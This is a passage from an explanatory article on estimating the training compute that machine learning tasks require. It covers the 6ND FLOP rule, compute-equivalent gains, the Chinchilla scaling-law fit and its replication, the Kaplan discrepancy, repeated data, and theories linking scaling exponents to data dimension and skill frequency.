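# Estimating how much training a machine learning task requires, and how better architectures and post-training reduce it

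## What a training requirement is and how it is measured

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model. A training requirement is the least training compute that a given method needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. For example, it could be the fewest operations that a certain kind of neural network, trained on a certain collection of text, needs to answer 60% of the questions in a certain exam correctly. Models trained with more compute generally perform better, so people who plan models or forecast what others will build want to predict requirements before training starts. They also want to know what lowers requirements. Better network designs, better data and work done after the main training run have all reduced the compute needed to reach a given level, in some cases many times over.

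### What training does

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has about 175 billion parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

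Training repeats one cycle many times. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through the network to get its predictions. The loss measures the error of those predictions. It is the average, over all tokens predicted, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. In the backward pass, the computer works out how much a slight change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss and starts the next batch. Kaplan and colleagues ran 250,000 of these steps by default, each on 512 stretches of text of 1,024 tokens.

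Pre-training is the first, general stage of training, and usually consists of predicting the next token in a large body of text. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the good ones more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model. It requires only forward passes and does not change the parameters.

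### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. It is a count, although the same letters often stand for a rate, operations per second, in descriptions of computer chips. Older papers use the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, which comes to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Some authors treat a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves every figure. The guide followed by many later estimates, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, counts them as two. (Epoch AI is a research institute that gathers data on trends in AI.)

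For the usual kind of language model a short rule gives the total. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the computer adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter for each token, so a forward pass through N parameters costs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass has two results to produce at every layer. One is the effect of the layer's own parameters on the loss, which the update needs. The other is the effect of the layer's inputs, which are the outputs of the layer below, and without it the calculation could not continue downwards. Each takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass costs about 4N. With D training tokens the sum is

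C = 6ND.

Kaplan and colleagues used this rule in 2020, and *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, derives the same factor of six. Epoch AI also checked the ratio of backward to forward operations with a profiler, a program that counts the operations the hardware performs. The ratio is 1:1 in the first layer, which has no layer beneath it, and can reach 3:1 with very small batches, where updating the parameters takes a noticeable share of the computation. For deep networks with large batches, it is near 2:1. The researchers had to correct for some operations the profiler miscounted, so the algebra is better evidence for the figure.

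OpenAI's table lists GPT-3 at 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Six times their product is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take ten years to perform that many.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 355 million | 250 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
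| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

A model's parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much compute its training took. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but DeepMind trained it on four times as much text, so their training compute differs by only about 3%, according to figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Qwen3-8B has about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than five times the compute, according to the list of open models in *UberWeb* (2026).

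For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N in the rule is the number of parameters used per token. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so setting N to 400 billion would overstate the compute about thirtyfold. Studies also differ on whether N includes the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left them out and the Chinchilla study counted them, so "compute" means slightly different things in those two papers. The discrepancy is largest for small models, where the table makes up a larger share of the parameters.

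The rule also omits part of the attention operation, in which the network relates each token to the ones before it. *CWM* gives this part as 6SdL FLOP per token, where S is the text length in tokens, d the network's width and L its number of layers. A standard network has about 12Ld² parameters, so the omitted part equals S/(12d) of the rule's total. For a network 4,096 wide, that is 2% with texts of 1,024 tokens and 267% with texts of 131,072. OpenAI could reasonably ignore the term for GPT-3, judging that it typically came to less than 10%, but estimates for training on very long documents should include it.

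Reinforcement learning needs a different multiplier because the model must generate the text it trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N per token for generating the answers and 6N for learning from them. Some set-ups also compare the model with a frozen reference copy of itself, which adds another 2N. The total is therefore 8N or 10N per token, compared with 6N in pre-training.

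### Why a task has no single requirement

A training requirement is the least compute that would be enough for a task. The compute used in a finished run is easy to count, but it gives only an upper bound on the requirement. Kaplan and colleagues used C_min for the least compute that reaches a given loss. They defined it for training with small batches, which waste the fewest operations. Real runs use larger batches to finish sooner, which takes more compute.

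The minimum also depends on everything the definition leaves open. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind most present language models, began in 2017 as a translation system, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This estimate assumes 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, with 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token in the forward pass and three times that in total. GPT-3 can also translate, but its training took roughly 45,000 times as much compute. The 2017 system learned from sentences paired with their translations and could only translate, whereas GPT-3 learned translation from general text along with many other things, so neither figure is the compute needed for translation in general. Even for one of these methods, the compute needed depends on the languages and the quality of translation wanted.

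The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of method. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* recounts that Erdil and Besiroglu, in a 2022 study of how quickly the compute needed for image recognition was falling, got halving times that differed by up to a factor of ten depending on the target accuracy. The same essay shows that progress in language modelling also looks different depending on the measure. Loss on standard texts fell fairly steadily over the years, whereas the length of text that models could handle grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply.

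Training data can change the requirement even when the task and the target score stay the same. DistilBERT is a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one, Google's BERT, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute. Nearly matching BERT this way therefore takes about 3% of BERT's training compute if BERT is already available, or about 103% if BERT must be trained first.

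### The final run, the experiments and the use of the model

Whether to include the teacher's training in DistilBERT's total is an accounting choice. A larger one is whether to count everything a developer does before the final run. By convention, training compute covers only the run that produced the finished model. It excludes smaller trial runs, the generation of synthetic training data, and models that are never released.

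*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies, and finds that most of the money went to other work. The share spent on final runs was 9.6% at OpenAI, out of about $5 billion in 2024. At two Chinese companies that had just published accounts for their stock-market listings, it was 22.6% (MiniMax, out of $141 million) and 12.3% (Z.ai, out of $216 million). The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. The OpenAI figure is also uncertain because Epoch AI took the company's overall spending from press reports of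 investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year.

All of these figures are shares of spending. The final run's share of the operations is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, by these figures the whole effort costs roughly four to ten times as much as the final run. A training requirement therefore measures what a developer needs when they already know the recipe, and it can badly understate what it took to find that recipe.

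Running a model takes further compute after training. Inference uses about 2N FLOP per token, compared with 6N in training, so total inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For GPT-3, this happens at 900 billion tokens. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, compared with the $5 billion it spent on research and development. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.38 billion went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. This estimate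 does not separate final training runs from experiments.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Improvements to models are hard to compare when they are measured in different units, such as ten more points on a mathematics test and a 2% lower loss. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such improvements into training compute. It measures the score of a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement, and then estimates the compute C′ at which a model without the improvement would reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. The models without the improvement should divide their compute well between model size and data, since a badly balanced baseline would make any improvement look better than it is.

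Suppose a model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 40% on a mathematics test, and fine-tuning on worked solutions raises its score to 52%. Suppose also that reaching 52% without fine-tuning would take 4 × 10²² FLOP of training. The gain from fine-tuning is then 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain, so the fine-tuned model has an effective compute of 4 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning has reduced the compute required to score 52% from 4 × 10²² FLOP to 10²² FLOP plus whatever the fine-tuning itself used.

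The factor of 4 carries over to other models only if the improvement gives the same gain at every scale. Epoch AI describes this simple case as a graph of capability against training compute in which the improvement shifts the whole line to the left by a fixed factor. If the slope of the line also changes, there is no single factor. Suppose the improved method needs 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the original 40%. The gain is then 2 when measured at 40% and 4 when measured at 52%. The extra compute that an old method needs to match a new one can therefore differ from the compute that the new one saves in matching the old, and *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* criticizes discussions for often conflating the two. Some architecture changes do give larger gains at larger scale.

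In practice C′ is often unknown, because nobody has trained the model needed to measure it. Davidson and colleagues worked from published scores, without running their own experiments, and looked for cases in which an improved model beat a larger one without the improvement. Such a case gives a lower bound on the gain. If the largest unimproved model in the invented example was trained with 3 × 10²² FLOP and scored 48%, they could report only that the gain is above 3.

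A gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. Fine-tuning on worked solutions may do nothing for questions about history, where its gain would be 1, whereas four times the training compute would probably have improved results on both the original test and the history questions. The gain doesn't account for any extra compute used at inference. Davidson and colleagues list that separately, and among the methods they surveyed it ranges from no increase to a hundredfold or more.

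## Predicting loss from model size, data and compute

Next-token prediction is the task for which training requirements are easiest to predict, because researchers can read off the loss at any point of any run. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, proposed the form that most later work starts from. A model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, has the loss

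L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know which name follows "my sister is called". The term A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network that has only N parameters. The term B/D^β is the further loss from stopping after a finite number of training steps on a finite sample of text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more training compute can remove. Because the formula adds them, more data can make up for a small model only up to a point, since it shrinks B/D^β but leaves the loss above E + A/N^α. Likewise, a larger model cannot bring the loss below E + B/D^β.

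### Fitting the constants

The five constants have to come from experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and recorded the final loss of each. They searched for the constants that minimized the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They measured this gap with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but penalizes large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. The search program improves a starting guess step by step and can get stuck in a poor solution, so they ran it from 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the same grid of starting points and calls the approach widely used.

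Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best model size in two ways that don't need the formula. In one, they compared the training curves of many models to find which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the other, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of different sizes on each budget, fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size, and took its lowest point as the estimate. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in such fits. The parabola only approximates the real curve near the minimum, and under the formula that curve is lopsided unless α equals β.

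### The best split of a budget

A compute budget C fixes the product of N and D, since C = 6ND. Replacing D by C/(6N) leaves a formula in N alone. Setting its slope to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point a 1% larger model and 1% more data would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal split, N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^(1−a), where a = β/(α + β). Putting the split back into the formula gives a law for loss against compute:

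L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β).

All three of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods gave values of *a* close to one half (0.50, 0.49 and 0.46). With ten times the compute, one should therefore train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. For the compute used to train Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the methods predicted a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, far below Gopher's 280 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. They warn that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data as Gopher, so its training data may have included more of the test text. They therefore put more weight on question-answering tests, where Chinchilla also did better.

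### What the replication found wrong

The fitted formula disagreed with the other two methods more than it should have. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why without access to the original measurements. They recovered 245 runs from a published scatter plot. Each point's position gave the model size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs that used extremely little data for their model size and refitted the formula to the other 240.

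| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| a, exponent for model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| γ, exponent for reducible loss | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

The main fault was that the DeepMind team, when fitting the constants, averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the value being minimized so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the reported range for a, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow, since that precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

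A second fault was that the paper rounded β to 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. With 10¹¹ tokens of data, this rounding raises the predicted data term by about 13%.

According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted constants imply about 20, in agreement with the other two methods. The replication therefore supports the 2022 paper's advice but rejects its published formula. The refit is also imprecise. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B itself, and it rises to several times B when the five discarded runs are included.

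### From a target loss to a requirement

A requirement is the law read backwards: choose a loss, then solve for the least compute that reaches it. At the compute-optimal split the two reducible terms always stand in the same ratio, β to α, so halving their sum means halving each of them. With the refitted constants the steps are:

1. To halve A/N^α, N must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.3478) = 7.34.
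2. To halve B/D^β, D must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.3658) = 6.65.
3. Compute is proportional to N times D, so it must grow by 7.34 × 6.65 = 48.8, or about 49 times.

The loss law also implies that halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute, since 2^(1/0.1783) is about 49. A tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss.

The formula also gives the model size, data and compute needed to reach a given loss. For a target loss of 2.0, the reducible loss is 2.0 − 1.8172 = 0.1828. Under the fixed ratio, 0.0937 of this comes from model size and 0.0891 from data. Solving A/N^α = 0.0937 gives 47 billion parameters, and solving B/D^β = 0.0891 gives 880 billion tokens. The training compute is six times the product of parameters and tokens, or 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

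The original constants give 7.8 × 10²² FLOP for the same target, less than a third as much. For a target of 1.8, the original constants give about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the refitted ones make the target unreachable because it is below their floor of 1.817. Two fits to largely the same experiments can therefore agree fairly well within the range of those experiments but make very different predictions outside it.

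Most of the uncertainty comes from E, the loss floor. Nobody can measure it directly, and a lower floor with a slower approach to it can fit the data about as well. The standard error of E in the replication is 0.03, about a fifth of the 0.157 reducible loss at Gopher's budget. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used much smaller runs and found a γ of about 0.1 after fitting a floor. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss would take about 1,000 times the compute. The factor of 49 therefore depends on one set of runs and one fit, and estimates that use it should include that caveat.

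The constants also depend on which text the developers used and how they split it into tokens, so a loss of 2.0 on DeepMind's data reflects a different level of skill from a loss of 2.0 on another developer's data.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues recommended larger models

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws without a floor on the loss, such as L ∝ D^(−0.095) for data and L ∝ C^(−0.050) for compute. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the model should be more than five times as large but trained on less than twice as much text. At Gopher's compute budget, their fit gives roughly 500 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion and 1.4 trillion. Porian and colleagues say that Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

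Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations by training a model of each recommended size with 10²¹ FLOP. Kaplan's law recommended 4.7 billion parameters and theirs recommended 2.9 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss. They suspected that the laws disagreed because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. A model measured partway through such a schedule has a higher loss than it would if the schedule had ended at that point.

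Porian and colleagues later found that this was a minor factor. They reproduced Kaplan's result on two collections of web text, then removed the suspected causes one at a time and estimated the exponent a at each stage. The experiments took over 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
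| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the network's last result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both the parameter count and the compute. This omission understates the compute by about 10% for the largest of Porian's models and about 90% for the smallest. The counted share of the model rises from a small fraction to nearly all of it as models grow, so the counted size grows faster than the real size and the estimated exponent is too high.

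Warmup is the opening stretch of training, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models with small compute budgets should have finished training before that, but they needed extra tokens to get through the warmup. This made the best amount of data look too large at small budgets, so it seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased.

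The remaining problem was batch size. Each step used half a million tokens, so the small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and corrected for it afterwards, which lowered their exponent from a measured 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they tuned the batch size and reintroduced the other two errors.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. It starts from the Chinchilla formula, rewritten so that N excludes the embedding parameters. In DeepMind's models, the embedding table makes up half of all parameters when the rest of the network has about 10 million. The researchers simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range, from under a thousand parameters to 1.6 billion. They then estimated the exponent with one of Hoffmann's methods, using the model with the lowest loss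 at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.78 with the replication's constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five very small models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

That analysis doesn't identify the warmup problem, and Porian's experiments are far smaller than DeepMind's. But the main causes are fairly secure, because one study started from Kaplan's set-up and arrived at Hoffmann's exponent, while the other started from Hoffmann's formula and arrived at Kaplan's. The learning-rate explanation hasn't held up. Porian and colleagues recovered an exponent of one half with a constant learning rate, although lowering the rate during training gave a better loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still attributes the discrepancy to Kaplan's use of unconverged training runs.

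### Images, translation, speech and code

Similar laws hold outside web text. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Changing the architecture or the optimizer within one of these fields shifted the curve but left its exponent alone. If that is right, a better design divides the data requirement by a fixed factor, while the kind of data determines how steeply the requirement rises. The difference can be large: halving an error that falls as D^(−0.3) takes 10 times the data, and halving one that falls as D^(−0.1) takes about 1,000 times. (Why the exponents take the values they do is a separate question.)

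Exponents from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the formula as well as the data. For ordinary text, the data exponent is 0.095 in Kaplan's fit, which has no floor on the loss, and 0.366 in the replication's fit, which has one. Comparing Kaplan's text exponent with an image exponent from a fit with a floor could therefore make a difference in method look like a difference between text and images.

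The same caution applies to the exponent for model size. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) applied Kaplan's approach to various tasks beyond text. Porian and colleagues describe its results as roughly consistent with Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, but point out that it shares Kaplan's long warmup and incomplete count of operations. The agreement between kinds of data may therefore come partly from shared errors. Porian and colleagues also cite a study of plain multilayer networks without attention that found an exponent of only 0.35. In 2024 they considered it an open problem whether Hoffmann's split holds for vision.

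The best split of compute between model size and data varies less across kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiments on C4, a cleaned web collection, and on computer code from GitHub, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for model size. Kaplan and colleagues found that when they tested models on a different kind of text from the one used in training, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with the loss on the training text. A law fitted on one collection can therefore predict the loss on a similar one after adding a constant.

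### Repeated data

The formula treats every token as new. Hoffmann and colleagues never trained for a full pass over their data, so their runs contain no information about repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) extended the law with a large set of controlled experiments in which models read the same text several times. Repetition helped, by less with each pass. The extended law replaces D with an effective amount of data, which for U unique tokens read k times is

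D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(k−1)/R*)).

R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* were 15, four passes over the same text would be worth one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and 40 passes would be worth one pass over about 15 times as much. D′ cannot exceed (1 + R*)·U, however long training goes on (*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, 2025). The data term therefore has a minimum that no amount of compute can lower. When text is scarce, some losses above E cannot be reached with that method and data.

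Repeating data may also distort fits that don't account for it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported an exponent of 0.578 for model size on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs went through the collection's roughly 30 billion tokens more than once.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

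The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It doesn't include the compute needed to run the model after training, so developers who expect heavy use train smaller models on many more tokens. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 tokens per parameter.

The refitted formula shows roughly how such a choice trades training compute for compute in use. It predicts a reducible loss of 0.196 for a model of that size trained on that much data. A compute-optimal run would reach the same loss with about a tenth of the training compute, but its model would have 38 billion parameters and need nearly five times as much compute to process each token. The smaller model would save enough compute in use to offset its extra training after processing about 26 trillion tokens. These figures apply DeepMind's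 constants to a model with newer data and a newer design, at a ratio of data to size far from the compute-optimal ratio the constants were meant to find, so they illustrate the tradeoff but don't estimate it for Qwen.

Small departures from the best split between model size and data raise the loss only slightly. At Gopher's compute budget, a model half the optimal size trained on twice the data has a reducible loss only 3% higher, which about 18% more compute would offset. The rule is therefore useful even when followed only roughly, but the best ratio is hard to measure because quite different splits give almost the same loss. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP and above, their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

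### Extrapolating over many orders of magnitude

Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their scaling laws would eventually break down. They calculated that compute-efficient training used so little data that, as compute grew, the predicted loss would fall below the lowest loss achievable with that much data. They estimated that this contradiction would occur at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Two years later, Gopher was trained with close to this much compute.

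Hoffmann's formula removes that contradiction, but extrapolating it to larger budgets is uncertain. Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest of the fixed budgets, and its success is good evidence for an extrapolation of that length. It is almost the only such evidence in the paper, which has just two comparable runs at that scale and none in between. The researchers also found that the best model size departed from a power law as budgets grew. Separate fits to the small, middle and large runs gave different projections, and the trend suggested that the best models at very large budgets may be smaller than the law predicts.

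*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalyzed the 245 recovered runs, fitting each method to 80% of them and testing it on the rest, over 20 random splits. Kernel regression and a small neural network, neither of which assumes a particular formula, both predicted the held-out runs better than the Chinchilla formula did. Loss therefore depends on model size and data in some way that the formula itself, a sum of three terms, doesn't capture. But runs held out at random lie among the runs used for fitting, so the test measures how well a method interpolates. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) had argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by extrapolation instead, which is also necessary for forecasting training requirements.

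*Skaling* (2026) measured error both within the fitted range and in extrapolation. Its formula combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's interaction between model size and data. On one large published set of runs, it roughly halved the Chinchilla formula's error within the fitted range, from 0.77 to 0.41. At the farthest extrapolation, the two formulas had similar errors, 2.32 and 2.46, with overlapping margins. When the researchers fitted both to a reduced selection of the same runs, the new formula's long-range error was 1.57, against 9.82 for Chinchilla's. How well a formula extrapolates therefore depends heavily on which small runs it was fitted to, and a close fit to those runs is weak evidence that it will be accurate at a budget a thousand times larger.

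## Why some tasks need more training than others

Fitting a scaling law gives the exponent for one task but doesn't explain it, so the fit can't predict the exponent for a task that nobody has tried at small scale. Several theories try to derive how much training a task needs from properties of the task itself, such as the number of dimensions in which its data vary, how often it requires each skill, or how hard its solution is to find in small steps. Tasks learned by trial and error also need more training when the evidence that an action was good arrives long after the action.

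### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from a textbook problem. A model has to approximate a smooth function of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cubes with sides of length s, and let the model fit the function separately in each cube. There are s^(−d) cubes and each needs its own parameters, so N ∝ s^(−d). If the model outputs a constant within each cube, its error is proportional to s. If it fits a sloping plane, its error is proportional to s² and its squared error to s⁴. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, compute functions made of such flat pieces. Substituting s = N^(−1/d) gives

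L ∝ N^(−4/d).

The result also holds for the reducible loss in next-token prediction, because this loss grows with the square of the error when the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is 4 times as many for 8 dimensions and about 1,000 times as many for 40.

A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and learning would be infeasible if d were that large. Sharma and Kaplan propose that a network reduces its input to the few features that matter for the task. In their theory, the resulting points lie on a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold, and d is the dimension of that surface. They measured d separately, because the theory would be circular if d could only be inferred from the exponent. They recorded the output of a trained network's last hidden layer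 for thousands of inputs and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. The share of points for which the second distance is more than μ times the first is μ^(−d). For example, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points in one dimension, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

The theory did very well in artificial tests. Sharma and Kaplan used random "teacher" networks to generate functions of 2 to 19 inputs, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them on unlimited fresh examples. The exponent was almost exactly 4/d, where d is the measured dimension. When they used the pth power of the error instead of its square, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as the theory predicts. They also added together the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The combined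 task had the same exponent as the six-input teacher alone, although its measured dimension was close to the sum of the two teachers' dimensions. A task that splits into independent parts therefore has the exponent of its highest-dimensional part.

Natural data gave weaker support for the theory. Simple image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, matched the prediction well, although some overfitting made the measurement less clear. For language, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension of a small GPT-2 model was above 90. The theory allows this because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, and a function with special structure can be learned faster. However, a lower limit on the exponent doesn't predict how much training a task requires. The measurement is also doubtful, because the method is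 fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates higher ones.

The mismatch grows when the exponent comes from a fit that includes a floor on the loss. The theory describes only the loss above that floor, but the figure of 0.076 comes from a fit without one. The replication of the Chinchilla fit includes a floor and gives an exponent of 0.348 for model size, which implies a dimension of only 11 or 12.

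Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data. With D training examples on a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent is also proportional to 1/d. This case, which they call resolution-limited, applies when the model is large enough that only the amount of data limits its performance. In the variance-limited case, where the model's size is fixed and the data grow without limit, the gap between the loss and its final value shrinks as 1/D for any task. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues that both cases occur together at any point, with a task-dependent exponent for the scarcer resource and an exponent of 1 for the plentiful one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language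 Models* (2024) points out that the resolution-limited exponents matter more for predicting capabilities, because developers keep increasing both model size and data.

In Bahri's experiments, teacher and student networks again followed the 4/d rule, but the relationship on standard image collections was "less clear". Merging image classes into broader categories left the exponent unchanged, whereas using different images or adding noise changed it strongly. The inputs seem to determine how steeply the training needed rises. If so, the theory can explain why one task needs more training than another on the same inputs only by a constant factor, which it doesn't predict.

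*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) uses the theory in reverse, inferring a dimension d of at least 4/0.54, or 7.4, from a reported data exponent of about 0.54 for models of molecules. This calculation assumes the theory, so it can't test the theory without a separate measurement of d. In principle, one could measure d in a small trained network and use it in a forecast, since Sharma and Kaplan found that the measured dimension rose by only about 10% from their smallest networks to their largest. This isn't yet possible for language models, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still describes it as unclear how such theories apply to them.

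### Skills learned in order of frequency

Predicting text takes many separate abilities, such as adding numbers, closing quotation marks and recalling capitals. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a task consists entirely of such pieces, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a given skill or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also suppose that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the skill ranked k is useful in a share of examples

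p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

Suppose each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. After a network learns the first n skills, its loss is still higher by that amount on every example that needs a later skill. Its reducible loss is therefore proportional to the sum of p_k over all k above n, which is approximately n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). If a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it, D examples are enough to learn every skill with D·p_k ≥ τ, so n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

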